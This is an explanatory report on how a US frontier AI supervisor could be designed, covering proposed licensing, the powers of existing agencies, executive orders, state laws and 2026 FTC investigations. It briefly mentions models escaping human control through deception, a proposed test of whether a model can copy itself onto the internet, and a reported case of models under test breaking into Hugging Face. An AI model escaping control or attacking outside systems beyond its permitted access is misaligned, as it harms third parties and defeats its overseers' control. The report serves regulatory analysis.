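# Designing a frontier AI supervisor: new agency, existing regulators and enforcement powers

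## What a frontier AI supervisor is and what it needs in order to act

A frontier AI supervisor is a public body that checks whether the companies building the most capable AI models meet their legal duties, and can act against those that don't. Banks, airlines and drug makers already have supervisors like this. In 2023, US lawmakers, AI companies and researchers began to argue over whether AI developers should too. They disagreed about whether Congress should create a new agency or rely on existing regulators, and about what powers the supervisor should have over developers that break the rules.

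### Frontier models and the case for early supervision

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) adds a danger criterion, defining it as a highly capable foundation model that could have abilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. Developers train a foundation model on broad data, such as a huge collection of text, and people can then adapt it to many tasks. The paper's examples of dangerous abilities include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks and escaping human control through deception. The word "could" matters legally because the duties the paper proposes would apply before anyone knew whether a given model had such abilities.

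"Could be dangerous" is a poor test for a statute, so lawmakers have used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, as a stand-in. Anderljung and colleagues gave 10^26 operations as an example of a threshold. California's frontier AI law uses the same figure and adds further duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). With a compute threshold, a developer can tell before training starts whether the rules will apply, and anyone who can afford that much computing can probably afford to comply. But algorithms improve, so the same number of operations yields a more capable model each year, and a model below the threshold may come to be as dangerous as an older one above it. Anderljung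 and colleagues found none of the definitions they considered fully satisfying.

The 2023 paper *Frontier AI Regulation* bases its case for supervising developers before harm occurs on three difficulties. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and users go on discovering abilities after release. Safeguards against misuse are imperfect, and determined users find ways around them. Models also spread. Within a week of Meta's restricted release of its LLaMA language model in February 2023, users had posted its weights, the numerical parameters needed to run it, on several websites. A regulator that watches only hospitals or power plants would miss much of this, and a penalty after a catastrophe would come too late. The argument is weakest on how likely such a catastrophe is. The paper said that the models then in use did not yet appear to have abilities this dangerous.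 A shorter summary under the same title, by Anderljung, Schuett and Trager, three of the paper's authors, called the probability that the next generation would have them ambiguous but high enough to justify targeted rules.

### From legal duty to court review

Any supervisor depends on a chain of five things: a legal duty, information about whether the developer is meeting it, a finding of breach, a sanction, and review by a court.

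California's law shows how the chain works. The developer's duty is to report a critical safety incident, such as an intruder gaining access to a model's weights, to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Information about compliance may come from the developer's own report or from an employee, since the law protects whistleblowers. A finding of breach requires someone to establish that an incident met the legal definition and that the developer failed to report it. The sanction for a large developer is a civil penalty (a fine without a criminal conviction) of up to $1 million per violation. The Attorney General enforces it through a civil action, so a judge examines the case before the company pays. Under other statutes, an agency imposes the fine itself and the company may then challenge it in court. In both arrangements, courts can check whether officials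 had the authority and the evidence to act.

A scheme can have several of these elements and still leave a supervisor with nothing to enforce. Six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), they agreed to internal controls on their models, an internal team to check that the controls work, and an independent external auditor. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies later agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026. Those auditors may produce a lot of information and may well conclude that a company has fallen short. But because the accord is voluntary, falling short of it would not in itself breach a legal duty, so the accord gives no agency a violation to penalise.

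Anderljung and colleagues especially emphasize information, because every form of administrative enforcement depends on it. The powers they list include requesting documents for an investigation, inspecting sites, requiring audits and obliging developers to report serious accidents. A supervisor needs these powers because developers know far more about their models than any outsider does, but that same gap makes the powers hard to use well. Holding technical details of a dangerous model also makes the supervisor a target for thieves, so they recommend that it collect only the information it clearly needs and restrict access to a small number of staff.

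### How a US agency gets and uses power

A US federal agency has only the powers that Congress grants it by statute, so it has no general authority to stop dangerous conduct. A court can set aside an agency action that exceeds those powers.

Congress often writes a statute in broad terms and authorises an agency to supply the detail through rulemaking. If valid, the resulting legislative rules bind the public and the courts as a statute does, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026). The steps are set out in *Federal Rulemaking Process*, a guide from ATF, the federal bureau that regulates firearms and explosives. The agency drafts a rule, and a White House office reviews the draft if the rule is significant. The agency then publishes its proposal, gives the public at least 30 days to comment, revises the text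 and sends it back for a second White House review before publishing the final version. A frontier AI supervisor would use this process to turn a statutory phrase such as "assess the model for dangerous capabilities" into named tests with deadlines and pass marks.

Congress must choose how much to leave to rulemaking. Anderljung and colleagues considered letting an expert regulator keep a list of dangerous capabilities and revise it as the technology changed. This would let the regulator learn, but the list might also grow year after year until it burdened developers who posed little risk. One remedy, common in US administrative law, is for the statute to name the factors the regulator must consider before adding a capability.

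Agencies also decide individual cases by issuing orders, which apply to a particular company on particular facts, unlike rules, which apply to everyone in a class. For example, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees US securities markets, can revoke a company's registration and so effectively end public trading in its stock. An order to halt the release of one model would be a similar decision. A new rule takes at least months, so a legislator worried about fast-moving technology has reason to let the supervisor issue some orders from the first day. The statute must then specify clearly what facts justify an order.

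Who can overrule the agency depends on where it is placed in government. An office inside a department answers to a Secretary, whom the President can dismiss at any time. An independent commission is led by several members, whom Congress has traditionally protected from dismissal at will. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices consumer fraud and anticompetitive conduct, is the standard example. Its statute let the President remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and the Supreme Court accepted such protections in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* in 1935, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. Congress created many other agencies on the assumption that these protections were valid.

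That assumption no longer holds. The Supreme Court's majority in *Trump v. Slaughter* (29 June 2026) overruled *Humphrey's Executor* and held FTC commissioners' protection from removal unconstitutional. According to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), Chief Justice Roberts acknowledged that some offices carry no executive power, citing the federal courts and the Federal Reserve. A body that investigates and penalises AI developers looks much more like the FTC than like either of those. Congress could still put several commissioners in charge of an AI agency, who would at least have to deliberate before acting, but a designer can no longer count on a removal clause to shield them from the President.

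### Three routes to compliance

In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues set out ways a government might get developers to follow safety standards. Their paper has 24 authors, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, companies that would fall under the rules. In their summary, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager said it was healthy to suspect industry bias and invited readers to disagree in public. The standards were fairly modest. A developer would assess its model for dangerous capabilities and for how reliably people can control it, let outside experts test it, base its release decision on the assessed risk, and keep watching for new dangers afterwards.

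Self-regulation is the lightest way to secure compliance. Companies adopt the standards voluntarily, an industry body or outside assessor certifies that they follow them, and the government encourages the process. The paper describes this as useful groundwork, because regulators often build on private standards later. EU product-safety law, for example, has relied on technical standards since the 1980s to spell out what a legal phrase such as "sufficiently robust" means in practice. But the paper does not treat self-regulation as enough for frontier models. A certifier can gather information and conclude that a company has failed to meet the standards, but it can threaten the company with little beyond the loss of its certificate.

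Enforcement by a supervisory authority makes the standards compulsory and has a public body police them, with sanctions ranging from publicity and fines to exclusion from the market. Most of the examples cited come from financial regulation. The main limitation is that the penalty comes after the breach. A supervisor may learn that a developer skipped a test only when the model is already in public use. But if the law requires the test itself, the supervisor can punish the developer for skipping it even if no harm has occurred.

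Under a licensing regime, a developer needs the government's permission before it acts. To get permission, the developer must show that it has met the standards, and its model stays off the market until it does so. A supervisor that enforces after the fact has to discover a breach and prove it.

A licence could apply at two points. A deployment licence, needed before wide release, resembles the approval that a drug maker must obtain before selling a medicine. A development licence would apply earlier. The case for considering one is that thieves can steal a model before release, and that developers use models internally and test them on small groups long before any public launch. Other industries require approval at the development stage less often, but experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate before anyone may test them.

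Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities, where evidence points to possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. They thought licensing might overburden the developers of 2023's models and warned that it could concentrate power in the companies that held licences. A government could also combine the approaches by basing legal duties partly on voluntary standards and requiring licences for only a few models.

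The case for these powers rests mostly on analogy with regulators of finance, aviation and medicines, which already hold similar ones. The analogy does not show how much harm those powers prevented, and an AI developer may respond to them differently from a bank.

### What the authors left open, and their conditions for strict enforcement

The paper deliberately takes no position on which new or existing agency would be best, the question that divided Washington in 2023. It says so in a footnote to its discussion of supervisory authorities, though it calls the question very important. Its closing list of unresolved matters includes the question again, along with what checks would keep a government from abusing its power over AI. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager likewise asked, without answering, whether the United States needed a new body and, if not, which existing department would be best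 suited to the role.

The authors were more definite about what should be in place before a government turns to strict enforcement:

- Safety standards, and tests that can show whether a developer meets them, need investment first. Otherwise the law may fix immature practices in place.
- Technically informed people must update the requirements regularly.
- The rules should burden developers no more than public safety requires, with particular care for smaller companies and for research on making AI reliable.
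- The supervisor needs enough expert staff to judge what companies tell it. Without them enforcement weakens and the industry may capture its own regulator, so the authors suggested measures such as a waiting period before former officials may work for the companies they oversaw.
- The design should counteract the tendency of regulation to strengthen established firms.

According to the paper, the first of these was not met in 2023, when the field lacked robust methods for testing dangerous capabilities. The requirements are also somewhat circular, since a supervisor needs expertise and good tests to enforce well but may struggle to get either without access to the models. To deal with this, the paper proposes starting with standards and reporting, which governments could pursue at once, and adding harsher tools as the conditions for them are met. It recommends starting despite the uncertainty,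 because a regulatory regime is slow to set up and AI development is fast.

### The position in December 2026

In the United States, mandatory supervision of frontier developers exists only at the state level. California's law has been in force since January 2026. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, a new New York office will oversee large developers under the state's RAISE Act from 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois has also passed a law, which will require annual independent audits from 2028 (Tam, *United States*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would each place a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but none has become law.

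## Listing the powers that existing US agencies already have

Federal oversight of frontier developers still relies on laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. Before proposing new powers, a designer should list those that agencies already hold. Each agency's entry should give the statute, the event that triggers it, the remedy, and whether the agency can act before anyone is hurt. The last item matters most because the case for supervising frontier models rests largely on the need to act early.

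### What the FTC and three other agencies claimed in 2023

On 25 April 2023 the heads of four agencies issued a joint statement on discrimination and other harms from automated systems. According to the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, the signatories were Rohit Chopra of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees consumer lending; Kristen Clarke of the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division; Charlotte Burrows of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the laws against workplace discrimination; and Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC. Khan said in an FTC press release, "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books." In *Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan Regarding the Joint Interagency Statement* (2023), she wrote that existing laws already covered AI and that each of the four agencies had authority to combat harm from it.

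For three of the four agencies, this was a claim about how other businesses use AI. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons. The CFPB had issued a circular confirming that this duty applies whatever technology the lender uses, according to Manatt's *AI Gets Attention From Federal Agencies*. The EEOC had warned employers about hiring software, and the Civil Rights Division had filed a brief in a Fair Housing Act case over an algorithm that screened tenants. These statutes apply when a lender, landlord or employer makes a decision about somebody, not when a company trains a powerful model.

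The FTC went further in the joint statement, recalling its earlier warning that companies might violate the FTC Act if they deployed AI "before taking steps to assess and mitigate risks" (quoted in Conservative Daily News, 2023). That comes close to a duty to assess, but it was a prediction about how a case might come out. The FTC set no rule on which tests a company had to run or what results would be good enough. The law firm Kelley Drye thought that the statement did not necessarily break new ground and that it mattered for its urgency and the cooperation between agencies. JD Supra reported that nine agencies signed a successor statement in April 2024. The new signatories included the departments responsible for labor, housing, education, health and homeland security.

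Khan made a broader case on 3 May 2023 in a *New York Times* essay, "We Must Regulate A.I. Here's How". Much of it concerned competition, including her fear that AI would overwhelmingly benefit a handful of powerful companies (Fortune, 2023). She promised to "vigorously enforce" existing law "even in this new market", according to IAPP's *Khan*, and told an audience at a Manhattan bookshop that fraud laws already applied to AI businesses (CIO Dive). A critic at Truth on the Market (2023), a blog on competition law and economics, complained of missing the "here's how" part. The complaint is fair for frontier models, because even a vigilant enforcer needs a legal basis for examining an unreleased model.

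In July 2023 the FTC sent OpenAI a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena that an agency can issue before it sues anyone. These investigations are supposed to stay confidential, but the *Washington Post* published a leaked copy of the demand, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View*. Reuters' *US FTC opens investigation into OpenAI over misleading statements* (2023) put its length at 20 pages. According to the law firm Mintz (2023), the FTC wanted to know whether OpenAI had engaged in unfair or deceptive practices in handling personal data or exposing consumers to harm, including reputational harm. Akin Gump's *Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Opens Investigation into OpenAI* (2023) reports that the questions also covered how OpenAI trained its models and assessed their risks. The FTC could use the demand to obtain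 any risk assessments OpenAI had already done, but not to make the company do one.

Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, argued in a letter to the FTC that Congress had never explicitly authorised it to police AI, that its legal theories exceeded its authority, and that the agency would end up regulating protected speech.

### Medicines, cars and securities

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the strongest power of any agency on the list to act early, because companies need its permission before they sell most higher-risk medical devices. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software can count as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In April 2023 the FDA published draft guidance on how makers could get advance approval for planned changes to a device's machine-learning software. In October 2023 it said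 it had not yet authorised any device that ran on a large language model. Because the FDA's authority over software depends on intended use, a developer that sells a general-purpose model and makes no medical claims for it generally falls outside that authority, even if millions of people describe their symptoms to the model.

Carmakers need no such permission and certify their own vehicles against federal standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a recall if it finds a defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety, even if no one has died. Since 2021 it has also required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. In December 2023, after an NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add safeguards to its Autopilot driver-assistance software. NHTSA also runs its own crash tests and publishes the results. The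 Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) contrasts this with the Commerce Department's small AI testing centre, which has stopped publishing its research.

The SEC's powers depend on a connection to investors. In July 2023 it proposed requiring brokers and investment advisers who use predictive software, including AI, to eliminate or neutralise any conflict of interest the software creates with their clients. It also adopted a rule requiring public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Such duties may soon matter to frontier developers, since Anthropic filed for a US stock market listing in 2026 (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The SEC can punish a listed company for misleading investors about a dangerous model, but securities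 law does not let it decide whether the model is safe enough to release.

| Agency | Main statutes | Trigger | Main remedies | Can it act before harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | FTC Act, section 5 | Unfair or deceptive practice in commerce | Orders and court injunctions; fines mainly for breaking an order or a specific rule | Yes, if harm is likely |
| CFPB | Consumer Financial Protection Act; Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Consumer finance, including credit decisions | Refunds, fines, orders | Yes, through examinations of large lenders |
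| Civil Rights Division | Fair Housing Act and other civil rights laws | Discrimination | Lawsuits for damages, fines and injunctions | Rarely |
| EEOC | Title VII of the Civil Rights Act; Americans with Disabilities Act | Employment discrimination | Back pay, damages, changes to hiring practices | Rarely |
| FDA | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Intended medical use | Refusal of approval, seizure, injunction | Yes, for devices that need permission |
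| NHTSA | National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act | Vehicle defect or breach of a standard | Recalls, fines | Yes, once it finds an unreasonable risk |
| SEC | Securities Exchange Act; Investment Advisers Act | Statements to investors; conduct of brokers and advisers | Fines, repayment of profits, loss of registration | Partly, through disclosure duties |

### The FTC's unfairness test and its orders to delete models

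Of these statutes, section 5 of the FTC Act best fits a general-purpose model because it applies across most of the economy, whatever the product is for. To call a practice unfair, the FTC must show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Congress wrote this test into the Act in 1994. Because the test covers likely injury, the FTC can act before anyone is hurt.

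Suppose a developer is about to release a model without having tested whether it helps people break into computer systems. The owners of those systems can't easily avoid the injury, since they may never have used the model. Whether the benefits outweigh the injury depends on how the FTC describes the practice. Releasing the model may bring its users enormous benefits, while skipping the test saves the developer only some money and a few weeks. The FTC would probably find it hardest to prove that injury was likely, because nobody had tested the model.

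Section 5 also prohibits deception, meaning claims or omissions that would mislead a reasonable consumer on something that matters to them. A developer is exposed to this charge if it publishes a safety policy and then ignores it, but much less so if it promises nothing. Relying on this prohibition alone would therefore give developers a reason to promise less.

In 2023, the FTC applied the unfairness test to an AI system in its case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. Rite Aid had used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC's complaint, the system produced thousands of false matches, which led staff to follow customers, search them or call the police. Much of the FTC's objection was that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it or tracked its errors afterwards. The settlement barred the company from using facial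 recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images it had collected, along with any models or algorithms built from them.

Rite Aid settled, so no judge ruled on the theory. In an earlier deletion case, decided in 2019, the FTC's own commissioners found that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had deceived Facebook users to collect their data. They ordered the firm to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from them. The firm was bankrupt by then and did not defend itself, so the decision is also a weak precedent.

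Deleting the model as well as the data prevents the company from keeping what it gained by breaking the law. For a frontier developer, that could mean losing a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. But in both cases the FTC tied deletion to data that the company had collected or used improperly. The FTC would need some other ground to seek deletion of a model that was trained on lawful data and later proved dangerous.

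### Testing existing law on an unreleased model

A designer can see the gaps more clearly by following one case through. Suppose a developer has trained a general-purpose model and plans to sell access to it next month. Does any federal agency have jurisdiction over the developer? Does the developer have a duty to assess the model's dangers? Can an agency get information about the model, and can the agency stop its release?

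The FTC has jurisdiction over a for-profit developer. The FDA and NHTSA would have authority once somebody built the model into a medical device or a car, and the CFPB and EEOC once a lender or an employer used it. There is some doubt about whether the FTC could act on the worst harms from a frontier model, such as a biological attack, because they would fall on the public at large and the FTC would have to treat them as injuries to consumers.

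None of the federal statutes in the table requires developers to test a general-purpose model for dangerous capabilities. The FTC's 2023 warning comes closest to such a requirement. In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order on testing models before release, but participation is voluntary, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News in *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*.

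The FTC has stronger powers to obtain information. If it suspects a violation, it can send the developer a civil investigative demand. It can also order companies to file reports for a study under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, even if it suspects no violation. It did so in 2024 when it examined partnerships between large cloud companies and AI developers (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). Both tools require the FTC to know that there is something to ask about, and a company can contest the request or delay its answers. Both may well be too slow if a release is a month away.

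The FTC would have to go to court to stop the release. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets it seek an injunction when it has reason to believe a company is about to violate the law. It would need evidence and a judge who accepted a fairly new reading of "unfair", and courts have become less willing to let agencies interpret old statutes broadly. The government has other options under national security law, including the export controls it placed on Anthropic's models in June 2026.

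The missing duty is the most serious of these gaps because it weakens everything else. If a statute required an assessment, the FTC could ask for the results, and a judge would have a specific requirement to enforce. Congress has often given the FTC new duties to enforce in this way. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, for example, treats a breach of its rules as a breach of an FTC rule, so companies can be fined for a first offence.

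### The reporting duty under Executive Order 14110

In October 2023 President Biden tried to fill the information gap without Congress by issuing Executive Order 14110. Section 4.2 told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models", meaning powerful general models that could seriously threaten security or public health. Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights, how they protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

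The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute best known for letting the government put its orders ahead of those from a factory's other customers. Section 705 lets the President demand information needed to administer the Act, including whether US industry can supply the national defence. The argument was that the government could hardly judge the country's capacity in military AI without knowing which powerful models existed and how secure they were. Anyone who wilfully refused to comply risked a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison.

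The order did well on information but much less well on the other three questions about the unreleased model. It gave the government jurisdiction over large developers and information about what they were training. It required developers to report test results but not to run a full set of tests, and it gave no official the power to block a release.

In January 2024 the White House said that Commerce had begun to compel these reports. In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule to make them quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The revocation ended the instruction to collect the reports, which was the only federal reporting duty aimed specifically at frontier developers. Because it did not repeal the Defense Production Act, a later President could rebuild the programme under section 705, as long as Congress keeps renewing that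 section, but a successor could end the programme just as quickly.

### How much of the 2023 guidance remains

The agencies have also withdrawn much of what they said in 2023. The EEOC removed its AI guidance for employers from its website in January 2025. That April, Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, which concern practices that disadvantage a group whether or not anyone intended it. Much of the 2023 joint statement was about this kind of harm. The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, and the SEC dropped its proposal on predictive software in June. The FDA, by contrast, completed its guidance on changes to machine-learning devices in December 2024. NHTSA loosened its crash-reporting order in 2025 but kept it.

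The statute remains in force after an agency withdraws its guidance, so a lender must still explain why it refused someone credit. But the withdrawal changes how likely the agency is to bring a case and how well a company can predict what the agency expects.

The most telling reversal for frontier developers came in December 2025, when the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, a company that sold an AI writing assistant. The FTC had accused Rytr in 2024 of giving users the means to produce fake reviews. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented, arguing that a general tool was not unlawful just because users might commit fraud with it, and he became chair in January 2025. If his reasoning holds, the FTC's power over unfair practices is weak against a developer whose only fault is that others might misuse its model.

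### The FTC inquiry of 2026

Ferguson's FTC nevertheless opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Walker (2026) reports in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed in July that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the inquiry on 30 September. The inquiry also covers METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, according to Capelouto and Gold (2026) in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*.

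On 14 October the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands to CBS News, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The details of their scope come from one unnamed person familiar with the matter, cited in *Scoop* (Curi, 2026). That person said that each demand was more than 50 pages long, that the FTC asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and that it planned to make top executives testify.

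The request for marketing material suggests a deception theory, in which the companies claimed more safety than they delivered. The questions about incidents and safeguards fit an unfairness theory better. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* notes that the FTC has used its authority before against companies that failed to take reasonable measures to secure consumers' data. Unlike Rytr, a case over the 2026 incidents would not depend on what a customer might do, which helps the FTC. The models themselves attacked outside systems during the developers' own tests. Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests hack someone. He has also accused AI firms of frightening the public to get a regulatory "moat" against smaller competitors, so his interest in these incidents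 does not show that he wants a licensing regime.

The FTC confirmed the inquiry but did not say whether it had found any violation. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that FTC investigations can result in civil penalties, but for a first breach of section 5 the usual result is an order about future conduct. FTC orders often last 20 years and can require regular outside assessments. Through a settlement, the agency might therefore require assessments of OpenAI or Anthropic that federal law does not otherwise require, but this duty would not apply to competitors that are not under such an order.

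The Justice Department has also relied on existing law. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* reports that on 5 November the department announced a task force to coordinate its civil and criminal AI cases. STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) reports that in December it issued guidance for prosecutors on judging companies' AI compliance programmes, emphasising monitoring, independent testing and limits on what a system may do unsupervised. Neither step created an offence. Under the guidance, a developer's failure to test might count against it, but only if prosecutors were already pursuing it for breaking some other law.

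The White House has used stronger language than its legal powers support. In October its Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force whose leaders include Ferguson, told developers that they must report and remedy incidents. The statement named no enforcement mechanism or penalty, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting. Two days later its chair, Jay Clayton, called the government the "cop on the beat" while the task force was still considering whether to make reporting mandatory, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

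The task force has since urged agencies to hold back from some enforcement. Shorouk News, citing Bloomberg, reports that officials advised agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would be more willing to report them. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* instead describes relief for companies whose defences an AI attack has overwhelmed. Relief for these victims would leave OpenAI and Anthropic exposed to the FTC inquiry, while relief for developers that report incidents could take away much of the FTC's case.

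## Deciding between a new agency and existing regulators

If Congress creates the missing duty to test frontier models, it could assign enforcement to an existing agency or set up a new one for AI. Companies and senators debated this choice publicly in 2023, and legislators still use most of those arguments.

### The Senate hearing of 16 May 2023

On 16 May 2023 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on rules for AI. The subcommittee's chair was Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and its senior Republican was Josh Hawley. The witnesses were Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI; Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of current AI; and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer.

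According to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Altman wanted a new agency to license any AI project above a certain scale of capabilities, with the power to revoke licences. Models would have to pass specific safety tests before release, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet. Independent experts would then audit whether the model met the standards. He thought training compute was the easiest way to decide which models needed a licence, but he preferred to set the threshold by what a model could do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents.

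He also told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licence was meant for AI as it progressed towards artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work), not for what models could do at the time. By that account, GPT-4 might not have needed a licence.

Marcus wanted a cabinet-level organisation. He accepted that agencies such as the FTC could respond in some ways, but he thought there were too many risks, and the technology was moving too fast, for each agency to handle its own part. The new agency would review a model's safety before a company released it to something like 100 million people, roughly as the FDA reviews a medicine. It would keep monitoring the model after release and could order the company to withdraw it.

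*Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM* (2023) asked Congress for "precision regulation", which would put the strictest rules on the riskiest uses of AI and require companies to assess the impact of those uses. Montgomery called regulating AI apart from its applications "a serious error". She compared AI to a wrench that a mechanic can use on a desk or an aeroplane, since the law sets different rules for desks and aeroplanes but doesn't regulate wrenches. Her examples of risky uses were credit, housing, employment and law enforcement, where laws and public bodies already existed. But her plan also placed one duty directly on developers, to disclose technical information about a model's development, performance and training data.

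Senator Lindsey Graham asked IBM's Christina Montgomery whether the United States should have an agency to regulate the technology, and she answered, "I don't think so." But she also told him that some AI tools might need a licence. She told Senator Chris Coons that existing regulators could deal with real risks immediately, and when he objected that they lacked money and legal powers, she agreed. Later Senator Cory Booker asked whether she could imagine a need for a nimble agency to monitor AI, and she said, "Oh, absolutely." But in an article for *The Hill* after the hearing, Montgomery (2023) argued that Congress should invest in what it had and "not create something new from scratch".

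According to the law firm Pillsbury, senators Durbin, Graham, Welch and Booker supported the idea of a federal AI agency at the hearing. The two senators who led the subcommittee were more doubtful. Blumenthal worried that a new agency would lack resources, and Hawley worried that the industry would control it.

### Microsoft's and Google's alternatives

Nine days later Microsoft published a plan that used both approaches. In *Governing AI*, Smith (2023), Microsoft's president, divided the technology into layers. The top layer is applications, such as a bank's software for judging loans. Smith thought existing laws and regulators could handle most of these, provided the regulators hired people who understood AI. He endorsed Altman's call and proposed a new agency to license the most capable models, which sit below the applications. The licence conditions would include advance notice of large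 training runs, tests by internal and external experts before release, and monitoring afterwards.

The data centres that train and run these models form the bottom layer, and Smith would license their operators too. Operators might have to report any use of computing power that looked like a large training run. A regulator could then find developers that had never applied for a licence. The plan would have affected Microsoft in two ways, because it ran the data centres where OpenAI trained its models and sold access to those models.

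Google opposed creating a new AI agency and supported a "hub-and-spoke approach" instead, according to Reason's *Google Comes Out Against a 'Department of A.I.'*. It was responding to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, which had asked the public in April 2023 how to hold AI systems to account. The hub would be a central agency such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and had published voluntary guidance on managing AI risks in January 2023. The spokes would be the sectoral regulators, which would take the hub's advice and oversee AI in their own industries. Google argued that AI would raise different issues in finance and health care, and that regulators in those fields had relevant expertise, as quoted in Newsio's *Google challenges OpenAI's calls for government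 A.I. czar* (2023).

NIST has no enforcement powers, as the Washington Examiner's *A ‘Department of AI’?* pointed out, so Google's plan could be only as strong as the regulators that NIST advised. Other respondents to the NTIA also preferred to build on what existed. The consumer organisation Consumer Reports thought the FTC was the best-suited body, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023), which represents businesses, wanted Congress to fill gaps in existing law. In contrast, *Comments of Public Knowledge* (Garcia, 2023), from a group that campaigns on technology policy, stressed that measures to hold AI companies accountable must be enforceable and under democratic control.

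Each company's proposal suited its business fairly well, though a self-interested proposal may still be right. IBM sold AI mainly to other businesses, many of them in regulated industries, and OpenAI was far enough ahead to cope with a licensing requirement that might slow its rivals.

### The commission bills, the Blumenthal-Hawley framework and the UK white paper

Two days after the hearing, senators Michael Bennet and Peter Welch reintroduced the Digital Platform Commission Act. The bill would have created a five-member commission to oversee online platforms. The 2023 version extended the definition of a platform to companies offering content generated mainly by algorithms. Welch had argued at the hearing that Congress could not keep up with technology. Congress had once set up commissions for the railways and the securities markets, and he thought it should do the same for social media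 and AI.

In July, senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act. Their commission would also have regulated platforms, and the largest would have needed a licence that the commission could revoke for repeated serious misconduct. The licence requirement depended on a platform's size, which is a poor guide to what a frontier model can do, so a developer with a dangerous model and few users might not have needed a licence. Neither bill became law.

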